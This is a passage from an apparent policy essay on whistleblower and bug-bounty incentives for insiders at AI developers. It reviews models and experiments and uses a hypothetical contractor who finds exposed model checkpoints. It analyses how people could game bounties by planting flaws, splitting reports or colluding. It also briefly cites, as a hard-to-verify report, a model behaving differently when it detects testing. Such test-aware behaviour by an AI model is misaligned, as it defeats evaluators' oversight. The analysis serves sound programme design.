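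Robert Innes extended this reasoning in 1999 to harm that an offender can repair. Offenders who confess can repair the damage at once, while those who hide it repair it only if the authority catches them. If a repair costs 5 and prevents 40 of harm, each repair produces a gain of 35. Without confessions, offenders repair a quarter of the breaches, so the average gain is 8.75 per breach. If everyone confesses, it is 35. This argument formalises the case for early disclosure, which is strongest for flaws that get worse with time.

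Both results hold only if there is a real chance of detection. The contractor is a minor offender of this kind, since she opened a directory she had no reason to open. If she thinks nobody will check the logs, she won't accept any penalty for owning up. Present bias makes her even harder to persuade, because the penalty for confessing comes now and the penalty for getting caught comes later. With a β of 0.7, she would confess only if the fine for confessing were below 17.5.

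A developer can sensibly waive the penalty altogether for an insider who, like her, was only curious, because it has far more to lose from leaving its checkpoints open than from waiving the penalty. Waiving it for someone who copied the weights would be a mistake, because that person could look for a buyer first and confess only if they failed to find one.

### How large an award should be

When an employee reports someone else's wrongdoing, the authority has to consider innocent employers too. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who then decides whether to report it. The employee loses something by reporting, such as friends or future jobs. The employee can also accuse an innocent employer, with some chance of success.

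The more employees stand to suffer for reporting, the higher the best award, because they need more money to come forward. Beyond some point the best award drops to zero, because the suffering of whistleblowers outweighs the benefit of enforcing the law. The risk of false reports has a similar effect. An employer who might be accused anyway gains less by obeying the law, so the authority has to raise the award to make breaking the law riskier. If false reports are likely enough to succeed, an award large enough to deter the employer would mostly encourage lies, and the authority should offer nothing.

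Givati's result depends on weighing the whistleblower's losses against the benefit of enforcement. If the violation could cause a disaster, that benefit far exceeds the loss of one person's career, so an authority would want to pay for a report even when the whistleblower stands to lose a great deal. The follow-up article, *Of snitches and riches*, concludes that less severe violations may deserve a larger award. One explanation is that a small penalty deters few employers unless a report is very likely. An award set as a percentage of the penalty instead pays least while the harm is still small.

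Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, add a penalty for false reports. The firm chooses whether to break the law, the employee chooses whether to file a case, and a court that sometimes makes mistakes decides it. The employee receives a reward R if the firm loses and pays a penalty f if it wins. Suppose the court gets one case in five wrong, whether the firm is guilty or innocent. A true report is worth filing if

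0.8R > 0.2f,

and a false one if

0.2R > 0.8f.

Insiders can expect to profit from true reports but not from false ones as long as the penalty f is between a quarter of the reward R and four times R. Setting the penalty equal to the reward works whenever the court is right more often than wrong.

Retaliation narrows the range of workable penalties. With a reward of 20 and retaliation that costs the employee 10, a true report is worth filing only if the penalty is below 30. If retaliation costs her 18, she stays silent even with no penalty, and the reward would have to exceed 22.5 for her to report.

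In this model the employee knows whether the firm is guilty, but an insider at an AI developer may be only half sure that what she has seen is a flaw. With the reward equal to the penalty, she would expect to gain nothing by reporting, even without retaliation. A penalty only for deliberate lies would spare her, but somebody would have to prove what she believed at the time.

The best policy also depends on why people report. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, model a regulator that offers no awards but chooses how readily to follow up reports and how severely to punish offenders. Employees may report to clear their consciences, do what is best for society, or hurt their employer. They find that the regulator should generally neither punish as hard as it can nor pursue every complaint, even if pursuing them costs nothing. Severe punishment could backfire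 because someone who wants the best outcome for society may hide a small breach if reporting it would ruin the company, while someone with a grudge will be keener to report it. AI developers probably employ more people who want the best for society than people with grudges, though nobody has measured this.

Based on 30 whistleblower cases from 15 industries, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay financial rewards. These cases are useful for understanding why people came forward, but not for estimating how many of their silent colleagues a larger award would have persuaded.

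### When managers stop telling staff

Large awards can also lead managers to withhold information from workers. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it outside the firm. With moderate awards, managers share what they know and workers fix most defects. With very large awards, managers expect workers to report any defect they learn of, so they don't tell them. The defects remain, and fewer people blow the whistle.

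For example, suppose the manager gains 10 from a fix and loses 40 from an outside report. He will tell the worker only if he thinks the chance of an outside report is below 20%. An award that raises the chance from 15% to 25% therefore produces no reports, because the manager stops telling the worker.

The result depends on the worker learning about defects from the manager. The contractor found the open checkpoints herself, so no manager could have kept them from her. But managers decide who can see test results, logs and incident reports. Developers already restrict access to these for security reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether a new restriction was a response to awards.

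Managers can also mislead staff rather than withhold information from them. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) presents a model in which stronger whistleblower incentives reduce misconduct but lead the manager to distort what he tells the employee. The firm loses overall only if the incentives are large and its value depends heavily on employees acting on accurate information. AI development probably meets the second condition. In a follow-up by Nan and two co-authors, *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, the manager chooses an early-warning system before anyone knows whether there is a defect. If the award is large and defects are likely, the system that maximises the firm's value is biased towards good news. This model may be the closest match to AI developers, which design the tests and monitors their own staff rely on.

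Large awards can also harm hiring and oversight. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, model an employer who turns down a productive worker for fear that she will report him. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* finds that encouraging whistleblowers can make an enforcer investigate less when no one has complained, and that auditors may then become less careful too. A developer would make the same mistake if it took silence from well-paid staff as proof of safety.

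In Iwasaki's model, as summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, internal reports increase with the external award only up to a point. They increase at first, presumably because employers take a warning more seriously when a regulator might pay for the same information. But an employee whose internal report prevents the crime gives up the award, and gains only by avoiding the non-financial losses she would otherwise suffer. Once the award is much larger than those losses, most employees prefer to report externally, and internal reporting eventually falls to zero. Finding the point where internal reports start to decline requires records from real award programmes.

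### Ways to game a reward

An engineer who deliberately leaves a permission open and reports it a month later for the bounty is committing fraud. If he values his job and reputation at 200 and would lose both if the developer caught him, planting a flaw for a bounty of 20 is worthwhile when he thinks the chance of getting caught is below 9%. That threshold rises to 20% for a bounty of 50 and 50% for a bounty of 200. Developers that raise their bounties therefore need to get better at tracing where flaws came from.

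A programme can discourage insiders from planting flaws for the reward by refusing to pay people for flaws in their own work. This rule is easy to enforce for ordinary software, because version histories show who changed each line of code. It is harder to enforce for a model's behaviour, which may come from a few documents among billions in the training data. Two engineers could also get around the rule by agreeing to report each other's flaws. And the rule gives nothing to an honest engineer who finds his own mistake, although he is often the person most likely to find it. Immunity suits him better than money, because a promise that he won't lose his job over the mistake helps him without giving anyone a reason to plant a flaw.

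If the developer bars its staff from bounties, an insider can tell a friend outside about the flaw and share the payment. Asking reporters to show how they found the flaw will expose some of these arrangements. For example, only someone with an account on the cluster could see the contractor's permissions fault, so an outsider couldn't plausibly claim to have discovered it. But anyone with access to a released model could have found a jailbreak, and the report won't show whether an insider gave them a hint.

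Paying insiders directly works better for genuine flaws. If an outsider's bounty is 20 and the friend wants half, an insider earns more by claiming a reward in her own name whenever that reward is above 10. Direct payment also means one fewer person knows about the flaw before it is fixed. For planted flaws, it only saves the engineer the accomplice's share. A reward for exposing the scheme might lead the friend to report him, but the friend could not safely claim it without immunity.

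Splitting one fault into several reports is less serious but much easier. Suppose the fault that exposed the checkpoints also exposed four other directories. If the developer pays 20 for each valid report, the contractor can send five reports and collect 100. Paying once for everything that a single repair would fix removes this gain, but it gives her a reason to report one directory, wait for a narrow repair and then report the next. The developer can prevent this by valuing the fault as a whole and paying for each report only what it adds to the total already reported, so that she earns the same however she divides it. Someone must then decide what counts as one fault, and it shouldn't be the developer alone, because the developer saves money by merging reports. With jailbreaks there may be no good way to decide, because a thousand different prompts can exploit the same weakness and retraining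 may stop only some of them.

Larger awards make collusion attractive. If an award exceeds the penalty, two people can commit a breach together, have one of them report it, and profit even after paying the fine. The standard remedy is to keep the award below the penalty, as US financial regulators do by awarding 10 to 30% of the sanctions. Buccirossi and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Spagnolo in which the first member of a criminal group to report receives a reward funded by the fines on the others. The group as a whole can't profit from this, and its members have good reason to distrust one another.

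This remedy fails when somebody else pays the fine. If two employees deliberately cause a breach and the regulator fines their company $100 million, a 20% award gives them $20 million to share, and the fine costs them nothing. The authority therefore has to refuse awards to anyone who helped cause the breach, which requires it to find out who did. A strict refusal would also discourage reports from people who played a small part in real wrongdoing, who often know the most about it.

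An award well below the penalty leaves room for a different kind of collusion. A company facing a fine of 100 can pay an employee 30 to stay silent and give up an award of 20, and both are better off. Buccirossi and colleagues warn that guilty managers can use internal reporting channels to find out whom to pay, and they advise authorities not to make employees report internally first. Buying silence gets more expensive as more people know. If six employees could each claim the award of 20, the company would have to pay at least 120 in total, which is more than the fine. If only two people can see the flaw, the company could buy their silence for little more than 40.

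### Paying before anyone has checked the report

A developer could counter present bias by paying part of the bounty on the day of the report and the rest once it has confirmed the flaw. Let R be the whole bounty, a the part paid at once, and c the immediate cost of reporting. For someone sure that the flaw is real, reporting today is worth a + β(R − a) − c, and planning to report next week is worth β(R − c). Today is better by

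(1 − β)(a − c).

The first payment therefore has to exceed the immediate cost of reporting, whatever β is. The contractor's cost was 10, so the developer could pay her 11 at once and 9 on confirmation. Reporting today is then worth 7.3 to her, compared with 7 for putting it off.

A colleague with the same β might have a hunch that has a 4% chance of being right, and writing it up takes effort he values at 1. If the developer pays only for confirmed flaws, the report is worth −0.4 to him, so he doesn't send it. If the developer pays 11 up front, it is worth 10.3. With 25 such colleagues, the developer can expect to pay 284 for one correct report, and its engineers also spend time checking 24 wrong ones. That time could be a greater loss than the money. Engstrom (2014) points out in *Whither Whistleblowing?* that as tips increase, an agency with a fixed budget has to ignore some or examine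 each one less thoroughly, so more whistleblowing can mean less deterrence.

The developer could demand its money back when a report turns out to be wrong. Repayment alone wouldn't stop the colleague, because he discounts it and the report is still worth 2.9 to him. A fine of 5 on top of the repayment would stop him. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* recommends this kind of screening for fraud cases. In their model, people with weak information stay away if they bear a cost when their claim fails, although a large enough bounty will bring them back.

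But the contractor may also be unsure whether the fault is real. Facing the same repayment and fine, she would report only if she were at least 58% sure. That threshold is lower than the 71% she would need if the developer paid nothing until it had confirmed the fault, but it is still too high. A developer would surely want to hear about a 50% chance that strangers can access its checkpoints.

The developer can do better by making the report less costly to the contractor. Suppose it keeps her name from her managers, promises not to hold the directory against her and accepts a short note, and that this reduces her cost from 10 to 2. A first payment of 2.5 is then enough, with the other 17.5 paid on confirmation. The 25 hunches would cost the developer 80 instead of 284, and requiring repayment plus a fine of 0.5 would make them not worth sending. The contractor would report even if she were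 only 12% sure.

Like same-day payment, the first payment works only if she experiences the money as a reward when it arrives. The lower cost helps either way, because she then gains 0.6 instead of 3 by waiting a week.

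## Experiments on delay, rewards and reporting

The contractor's β of 0.7 and her $10,000 cost of reporting were invented, but experimenters have measured some of the real quantities. In a laboratory, they can show participants a staged act of wrongdoing, vary what they earn by reporting it, and count how many report it and how many stay silent. Counting the people who stay silent is nearly impossible inside a company. The sums are usually a few dollars or euros, and many of the participants are students. Other researchers describe a fraud on paper (a vignette) and ask people what they would do. This lets them use realistic sums and question working managers, but participants don't risk losing a job or a friend by answering. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) cites a 2005 review as evidence that people's stated willingness to report predicts their actual reporting rather poorly.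 None of the researchers below recruited staff from AI developers.

### Delay

Real people seem to be less present-biased than the contractor. The meta-analysis that Reddinger cites found only slight present bias for effort and none for money, so an insider may be a little tempted to postpone writing a report but won't care much whether the payment comes today or next week. But the contractor's main burden is dread of a conversation with her managers, and an estimate based on tedious tasks may not apply to dread.

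People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want in a year's time instead of a prize today. The typical answers were $60 for a $15 prize, $350 for $250, and $4,000 for $3,000. They wanted four times the smallest prize but only a third more than the largest. If insiders are similar, a delay reduces the appeal of a $200 bounty proportionally more than that of a $20,000 one, so a developer with a backlog should pay the small ones first.

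Delay might also affect dishonesty. In the theory, selling stolen checkpoints is much less appealing if the buyer pays late. Bortolotti, Kölle and Wenner (2022), in *On the Persistence of Dishonesty*, tested a small version of this idea with 1,166 online workers in the United States. Each worker flipped a coin twice in private and reported the result. Two heads earned $2, and anything else earned 25 cents. If everyone had been honest, about 25% would have reported two heads, but 69% did. The share was 67.7% among the 198 workers paid within three hours and 72.5% among the 204 paid after a week.

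Delay didn't make people more honest. They cheated slightly more with a delay, but that difference could easily be chance. The experimenters planned for groups large enough to detect a gap of 13 to 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the two groups, a fall in cheating of more than about four points is hard to reconcile with these results.

The workers probably did mind waiting. In a follow-up, Bortolotti and her co-authors offered 201 people from the same pool a choice between $2 in a week and various smaller amounts immediately. About 43% always took the larger amount. Most of the others were impatient and gave up an average of 32 cents to get the money a week sooner. That is a far steeper discount than the 5% a year assumed for the contractor, as one would expect for such a small sum. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that people who lie think little about how much they gain,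 so making the gain less attractive has little effect on whether they lie. People may also neglect timing when they are weighing a moral question.

Another comparison in the same experiment is closer to the case of an insider who delays reporting what she knows. Some workers flipped the coins and reported immediately, while others flipped them a week before they had to report. Of those who waited, 66.5% claimed two heads, against 70.6% of those who reported at once, a difference that again could be chance. The experimenters had expected the workers who waited to conveniently forget unlucky results. People also did not cheat less when they knew they would have to repeat their claim a week later to get paid.

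These results weaken the hope that delayed payment will deter an insider who is thinking of selling. They aren't conclusive, because the workers stood to gain only $1.75 by lying and risked no punishment. Someone who steals model weights could gain or lose much more.

Delaying the gains from a lie also differs from delaying the reward for a report. None of the experiments described here varies how long a reporter waits to be paid. In the two laboratory studies of rewards below, the reward was part of the pay for a session of 90 minutes at most, whereas a government award may take years. Participants also had only one chance to decide, so they couldn't plan to report later. These experiments therefore don't directly test the theory's central prediction about delay, that a naive insider keeps postponing a report she means to make. A simple experiment could test this by showing people some misconduct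 on Monday, letting them report it on any day that week, and paying some of them the same day and others a month later.

### Rewards, fines and orders

Schmolke and Utikal ran the clearest comparison of ways to get people to report. They put 505 participants into groups of five, and everyone started with 100 points, worth €5. One member of each group could change the division of points, raising his own total and a second member's to 120, cutting a third member's to 60, and leaving the other two unchanged. One of the two unaffected members learned about the change only if somebody reported it, and could then punish the person responsible. Reporting cost six points, or 30 cents.

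The three members who knew about the switch but hadn't made it each said in advance whether they would report it. The computer then picked one of them at random and carried out that person's choice. The terms differed between groups. Some reporters received a reward of 10 or 50 points, and some people who kept quiet paid a fine of 10 or 50. In other groups the instructions simply said that members were obliged to report. The table shows the percentage willing to report.

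| Terms | Everyone | Gained from the switch | Unaffected | Lost from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33 | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Order to report | 55 | 47 | 41 | 76 |
| Reward of 10 | 77 | 44 | 88 | 100 |
| Reward of 50 | 89 | 78 | 94 | 94 |
| Fine of 10 | 91 | 87 | 93 | 93 |
| Fine of 50 | 94 | 94 | 89 | 100 |

Most of the people who lost points would report without any incentive, but the reward mattered to everyone else. The small reward more than doubled the overall reporting rate. Making it five times as large added only 12 percentage points, which might be chance. The number of reports rose by 16% while the reward rose by 400%, an elasticity of about 0.04. Among people who had gained from the switch, the elasticity was about 0.19. This group is perhaps the best match for staff who hold shares in the developer, though each figure for it comes from only 15 to 18 people.

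The size of a bounty can still matter, because even the small reward in this experiment exceeded the cost of reporting. Anyone who cared only about money already had a reason to report for 10 points, so raising the reward to 50 could persuade only people who were holding back for some other reason. The contractor's cost is $10,000, so raising her bounty from $5,000 to $25,000 would turn a loss into a gain, and the experiment did not test a change like that. In a 2013 experiment on tax evasion by Breuer, which Schmolke and Utikal describe, larger rewards did produce larger increases in reporting.

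Fines worked better than rewards, as one would expect if people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. But the experimenters knew who had seen the switch, so the person whose choice counted was always fined for keeping quiet. Outside the laboratory, the authority rarely knows who has the information, so Schmolke and Utikal think rewards are better there. Access logs might make fines workable for a few flaws, such as the open checkpoints.

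Ordering people to report raised the reporting rate from 33% to 55%. The effect was smaller than that of money, but the order cost nothing and worked in an anonymous game where nobody would have known who disobeyed. A developer could get a similar effect by writing a duty to report into its contracts, including those with contractors.

The groups were too small to prove much, but rewards may have had side effects. Only one of the 17 people who could make the switch did so when there was no incentive to report, compared with six of 18 when reporters could earn a small reward of 50 points. The people in charge of punishment deducted an average of 66 points for the switch when reporters got nothing, but only 34 when reporters got the small reward. Perhaps they thought less of a report that someone had been paid to make.

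Experiments on price-fixing raise a related worry about rewarding people who took part in the wrongdoing. In a 2007 study by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, lower fines for members who confessed reduced the number of cartels. When confessors also received the fines that the other members paid, participants formed many cartels and kept prices high. Bigoni and her co-authors later had participants play repeatedly, and rewards then led to a very high rate of confession and lower prices. Participants in a repeated game can learn that their partners will betray them, but two engineers who plan to plant one flaw and share one bounty have no earlier rounds to learn from.

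In a second experiment, with 364 participants and no rewards, Schmolke and Utikal varied who received the report. People who had lost points reported 76% of the time if the recipient had also lost, but only 44% of the time if the recipient was unaffected and 41% if the recipient had gained. They had reason to be wary of recipients who had gained, who deducted only eight points on average from the person responsible. A manager with a release date to meet also gains if a flaw goes unreported, and a bigger bounty doesn't change that. Having insiders report to a separate security or safety team might avoid this problem.

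### What other people will think

An insider may also worry about looking like a snitch. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, included this worry in an experiment with 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had one manager and two employees, who first worked on puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which increased a fund shared by the firm but took $1 from each of six other students, who played the public. An employee who reported this paid $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In about half the sessions the reporter also received $5.

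The experimenters also varied whether members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported, and whether the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money. The table gives the percentage of employees willing to report.

| Conditions | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden, no faces | 21 | 61 |
| Harm hidden, faces | 6 | 31 |
| Harm visible, no faces | 25 | 19 |
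| Harm visible, faces | 22 | 55 |

The reward made a large difference in three of the four rows, even though the employees had profited from the crime they were reporting. The faces discouraged employees from reporting when the public didn't know about the harm, presumably because they expected frowns. When the public did know, the faces encouraged reporting by employees who were also getting a reward.

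Most flaws that an insider could report early belong in the first two rows. Open checkpoints have not yet harmed anyone, and the public does not know they exist. For such cases, Butler and colleagues recommend paying whistleblowers and keeping them out of public view, the combination that produced the highest reporting rate in their study.

Members of the public were more likely to send approval to people who had been paid for reporting, perhaps because they took the payment as a sign that reporting was the right thing to do. But these were strangers with no stake in the firm, and colleagues who lose a bonus because of a delayed release may be less generous.

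The reaction to faces may also depend on a person's politics. Only left-leaning students responded to the chance of approval or disapproval, while right-leaning students responded mainly to money. Butler and his co-authors hadn't expected this, so they repeated the reward sessions with 153 students at a more conservative university in Texas, and report that the pattern held.

In the third row of the table, four of the 16 employees who were not offered a reward were willing to report, compared with three of the 16 who were offered one. Butler and his co-authors suggest that the reward may have displaced the employees' concern for the public, which would be a case of crowding out. But a difference of one person can't show that the reward discouraged anyone. The lack of any increase does need explaining, because the reward added 40 percentage points when the harm was hidden.

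### When payment backfires

A workplace experiment provides better evidence of crowding out. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Stefano Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence, and he gave some of them examples of the penalties that absentees might face. Of the employees who saw these examples, 15% reported a colleague when they were offered no money, and a smaller share did so when they were offered money. Fiorin attributes this to people finding it wrong to be paid for harming someone else.

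This result deserves more weight than any single laboratory study, because the participants were real employees reporting their own colleagues. It may apply to only some of the flaws at an AI developer. Reporting the open checkpoints leads to a repair and need not harm anyone, but reporting that a colleague skipped a safety test could get the colleague fired. An insider might well refuse money to make such a report. If so, a developer can make its bounties more effective by promising not to use reports of flaws to discipline the people who caused them.

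The effect of money also depends on how people already feel about reporting. In a 2010 survey by Feldman and Lobel, which Schmolke and Utikal summarise, people with a strong inner motive to report said they would do much the same whatever the law offered. People with a weak motive were most willing to report when the law set high rewards or fines. In a 2016 laboratory study by Stikeleather, participants were more likely to report a theft if they were well paid or felt morally obliged to report it. The better paid or more obliged they were, the less the employer gained by adding a reward. AI developers pay well and employ many people who worry about safety, so a bounty may bring in fewer additional reports there than elsewhere.

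Most studies of financial incentives for whistleblowers find that they increase reporting. Crowding out, in which payment weakens people's moral motivation to report, is probably too weak to reverse this in ordinary cases. Schmolke and Utikal looked for crowding out in their small-reward groups, where it should have been easiest to see, and found that reporting more than doubled. They point out that an even smaller reward might have backfired. The danger seems greatest when the report will hurt someone the insider knows, or when the programme advertises a reward the insider can't get.

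### Protection and unfounded reports

The contractor might care less about a bounty than about keeping her contract. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) studied what happens when reporting protects people from dismissal. Their 600 participants at the University of Hamburg played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. An employer could profit by breaking a rule at a third person's expense. An employee then decided whether to report the employer to a prosecutor, who decided whether to pay for an investigation. In the basic version, the investigation always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

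About half the employees were unproductive, and the employer earned more by replacing them. The unproductive employees therefore had a reason to report an innocent employer if that would save their jobs. The table compares three rules, with all figures in percentages.

| Behaviour | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if the investigation confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees reporting a guilty employer | 64 | 89 | 80 |
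| Unproductive employees reporting a guilty employer | 76 | 97 | 92 |
| Productive employees reporting an innocent employer | 14 | 38 | 5 |
| Unproductive employees reporting an innocent employer | 23 | 81 | 19 |
| Prosecutors investigating after a report | 93 | 65 | 79 |

Protection for any report increased reports of guilty employers, but it increased false reports even more. The share of reports that concerned a guilty employer was 71% without protection and 58% with it. Prosecutors responded to the rise in false reports by investigating fewer of the reports they received. The extra reports didn't deter employers, who broke the rule about as often as before.

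Some productive employees also filed false reports, even though employers almost never dismissed a productive employee who had kept quiet. Ten of the 44 filed a false report at every opportunity, and they tended to be more risk-averse than the 16 who never did. People may want protection simply because they are nervous, so a company is likely to receive many doubtful reports when it is cutting staff or, as with the contractor, when a contract is up for renewal.

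Limiting protection to confirmed reports removed most of the false ones without a significant fall in the true ones. Mechtenberg and colleagues warn against applying this result directly to policy, because real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm what they said. They also tried a version in which investigations missed 30% of violations. Employees reported guilty employers slightly less often, though this difference could be due to chance, and employers broke the rule more often.

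Every employee in this experiment knew whether the employer was guilty, so every false report was a lie. For an insider who is only half sure of a flaw, protection limited to confirmed reports has the same drawback as a fine for mistaken ones. The harm from false reports also depends on the flaw. An engineer can check within minutes whether an account opens a directory it shouldn't, so a few mistaken reports do little damage. A team may need weeks to check a claim that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If such claims become a common way to avoid dismissal, the team will probably start to ignore them, as the prosecutors did.

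### Waiting for the threshold

The theory predicted that an eligibility threshold would lead insiders to delay reporting until the penalty was large enough to qualify. The evidence for this comes from vignettes. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017), in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, described a fraud by a superior and asked participants how likely a potential whistleblower was to report it to a hotline. ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), a magazine article about the study, says the participants were 166 graduate accounting students, while Hellegaard's *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers* (2017), a university press release, says they included auditors and accountants.

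Participants thought a report was more likely when the whistleblower could collect a reward. When a reward programme existed but the fraud was too small to qualify, they thought a timely report was less likely than if there had been no programme, and that the whistleblower was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow.

Berger and her co-authors attribute the fall in timely reports to crowding out. When money is mentioned, people weigh what they would gain or lose by reporting instead of asking whether it is right, and below the threshold they decide against it. But strategic delay could produce some of the same result, since someone whose conscience is intact is also less likely to report in good time if they see that waiting six months would bring a large award. The two explanations call for different remedies. Removing the threshold should bring reports forward if people are only waiting,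 but if the programme has changed how they think about reporting, they may now expect a worthwhile payment for every report, however small the fraud.

The participants were also predicting what somebody else would do. This helps because people tend to flatter themselves when predicting their own behavior. In Feldman and Lobel's survey, respondents said they would report more often than others would. But predictions about other people may mostly reflect how cynical the participants were about whistleblowers who stand to gain money.

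Scheetz and Wall studied timing more directly in *Making Crime Pay*, a chapter in *Research on Professional Responsibility and Ethics in Accounting*, edited by Baker (2019). They remark that the effect of awards on when people come forward "remains undiscovered". Their first experiment, with office workers and managers, involved a fraud either above or below $1 million, the threshold for an award under the US Dodd–Frank Act. Only some participants learned about the award. Scheetz and Wall expected those who did to be less inclined to delay, but knowing about the act appeared to make them more inclined to, and the data suggest that some managers would delay reporting while the fraud was below the threshold.

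Scheetz and Wall then interviewed people to find out why. Many seemed confused about what the threshold measured, even with the text of the law in front of them. The $1 million refers to the sanctions the authorities impose, including penalties and interest, not the size of the fraud. An insider who doesn't realise this may wait for an $800,000 fraud to reach $1 million when the likely sanctions are already large enough. Waiting doesn't make her any more eligible, and it gives someone else more time to report first.

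Clearer rules would help some insiders, but they might also teach others to wait. In the last stage of their study, Scheetz and Wall gave accountants a short explanation of the award provisions and again asked about their intentions. They conclude from the whole study that greater knowledge of the law may lead to delay. The accountants were more cautious than the first group and tended to see whether an internal report worked before reporting externally. Sixteen people said they would never report, apparently because they feared job loss or retaliation. Neither a threshold nor when an award is paid matters to people like them.

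Larger frauds can also attract more reports for reasons other than money. In a 2015 experiment by Brink, Cereola and Menk, which Scheetz and Wall cite, participants were more willing to report false revenues when these made up 10% of a company's annual revenue than when they made up 1%. Someone may stay quiet about a small fraud because it seems trivial, without considering an award. Separating the two motives requires comparing programmes with and without a threshold for frauds of the same size.

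A threshold based on harm is badly designed for early disclosure, even if few people exploit it, because an insider who reports a flaw before it has hurt anyone is below the threshold by definition. If Berger and her co-authors are right, advertising an award to that insider could be worse than offering nothing.

### Options that vest tomorrow

Pay can affect the timing of a report even when nobody offers a reward. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, surveyed 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received stock options. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price once the option vests. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is overstating the company's earnings. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. In some versions the first quarter of these options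 vested the next day, and in others it vested in four years. The shares traded at $30, and the options let the manager buy them at either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them worthless for the moment.

Participants rated how likely they were to report to an anonymous hotline on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was highest, at 6.04, when valuable options vested the next day. It was 5.80 when worthless options vested in four years. The published averages imply that the other two groups scored roughly 5.4 to 5.5.

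Self-interest explains part of this pattern. Managers with valuable options that they can't use for four years have a lot to lose if a scandal sinks the share price, and they were among the least willing to report. But managers whose options are worthless tomorrow were no more willing, even though they have little to lose. Scheetz and colleagues propose that people report more readily when their situation is clear, either because the money is real and close or because it is so remote that they can think about morality. The data supported only the first half of this idea.

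The differences are small compared with how much individuals varied. The draft is marked as under substantial revision and relies on one-sided statistical tests. Owning options made no clear difference on its own, since a separate group of 216 people who read a version without options scored 5.85, about the same as the option holders' average of 5.69.

What people would do before reporting may matter more. Scheetz and her co-authors asked the participants whose options vested the next day whether they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. About 65% said yes, and 85% said they realised that this was insider trading. They were evenly divided over whether to sell before or after reporting. More self-interested participants were keener both to report and to sell.

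These answers show how a high score for willingness to report can hide a delay. The survey asked how likely people were to use the hotline, not when they would use it. A manager could honestly answer 7, wait for his options to vest, sell the shares and then report. The delay would be only a day if his options vest tomorrow, but a three-month wait could leave a flaw open until after a model's release.

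## Records from bug bounty programmes

Software companies have paid outsiders for real flaws since the 1990s, sometimes more than $100,000 for one, so bounty records don't depend on invented frauds or rewards of a few dollars. But most people in these records went looking for flaws, whereas the contractor found hers by accident. The records also show when someone reported a flaw, which may be long after they found it. They are therefore better evidence of how many flaws people report for a larger bounty than of how soon they report them.

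### Google's 2024 increase

Rewards in Google's main bounty programme barely changed between 2013 and July 2024, when the company raised them. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for flaws in the least important applications stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google's research arm, used the company's internal records to examine the effects of the increase.

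The study counted bugs rather than reports, because most reports lead to nothing and a few lead to several bugs. Removing duplicates and anything that wasn't a security vulnerability left 957 bugs from 487 outside researchers. The data covered the 18 months before the increase and the period from July to December 2024. The study excluded bugs found through grants and special events, which came with other incentives. For comparison, it used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software, where the posted rewards had hardly changed since 2022.

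In the simplest test, which compares monthly averages, Google received about 13 more bugs a month after the increase, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 22. Wang and colleagues also fitted separate straight lines to the months before and after July 2024 to see whether the count jumped in July or began to climb faster. Both estimates were positive, but each had about a 9% probability of arising by chance if nothing had changed. A sudden jump would be surprising anyway, because a serious bug can take months to find.

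The table shows the results by type of bug. Figures marked "about" follow from other numbers in the study.

| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | about 170% | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | about 210% | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
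| Most critical tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.142 (−0.698 to 1.803) |

An elasticity of 0.206 means that doubling the average payment brings in about 20% more bugs. Google's monthly spending on these bounties must have more than tripled, while the number of bugs rose by about a third, although the new bugs were more valuable on average.

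The elasticity of 7.24 for the most critical tier is uncertain, as its wide interval shows, because it is based on few bugs. There were six in the earlier 18 months (0.33 a month) and 20 in the later six (3.33 a month). One more bug in the earlier period would have reduced the elasticity to about 6. The increase is very unlikely to be chance, but Google also changed the categories in its rewards table in July 2024, so reviewers may have put some bugs in the top tier that they would previously have put elsewhere. Reports of exceptional merit, which don't depend on those categories, almost quadrupled.

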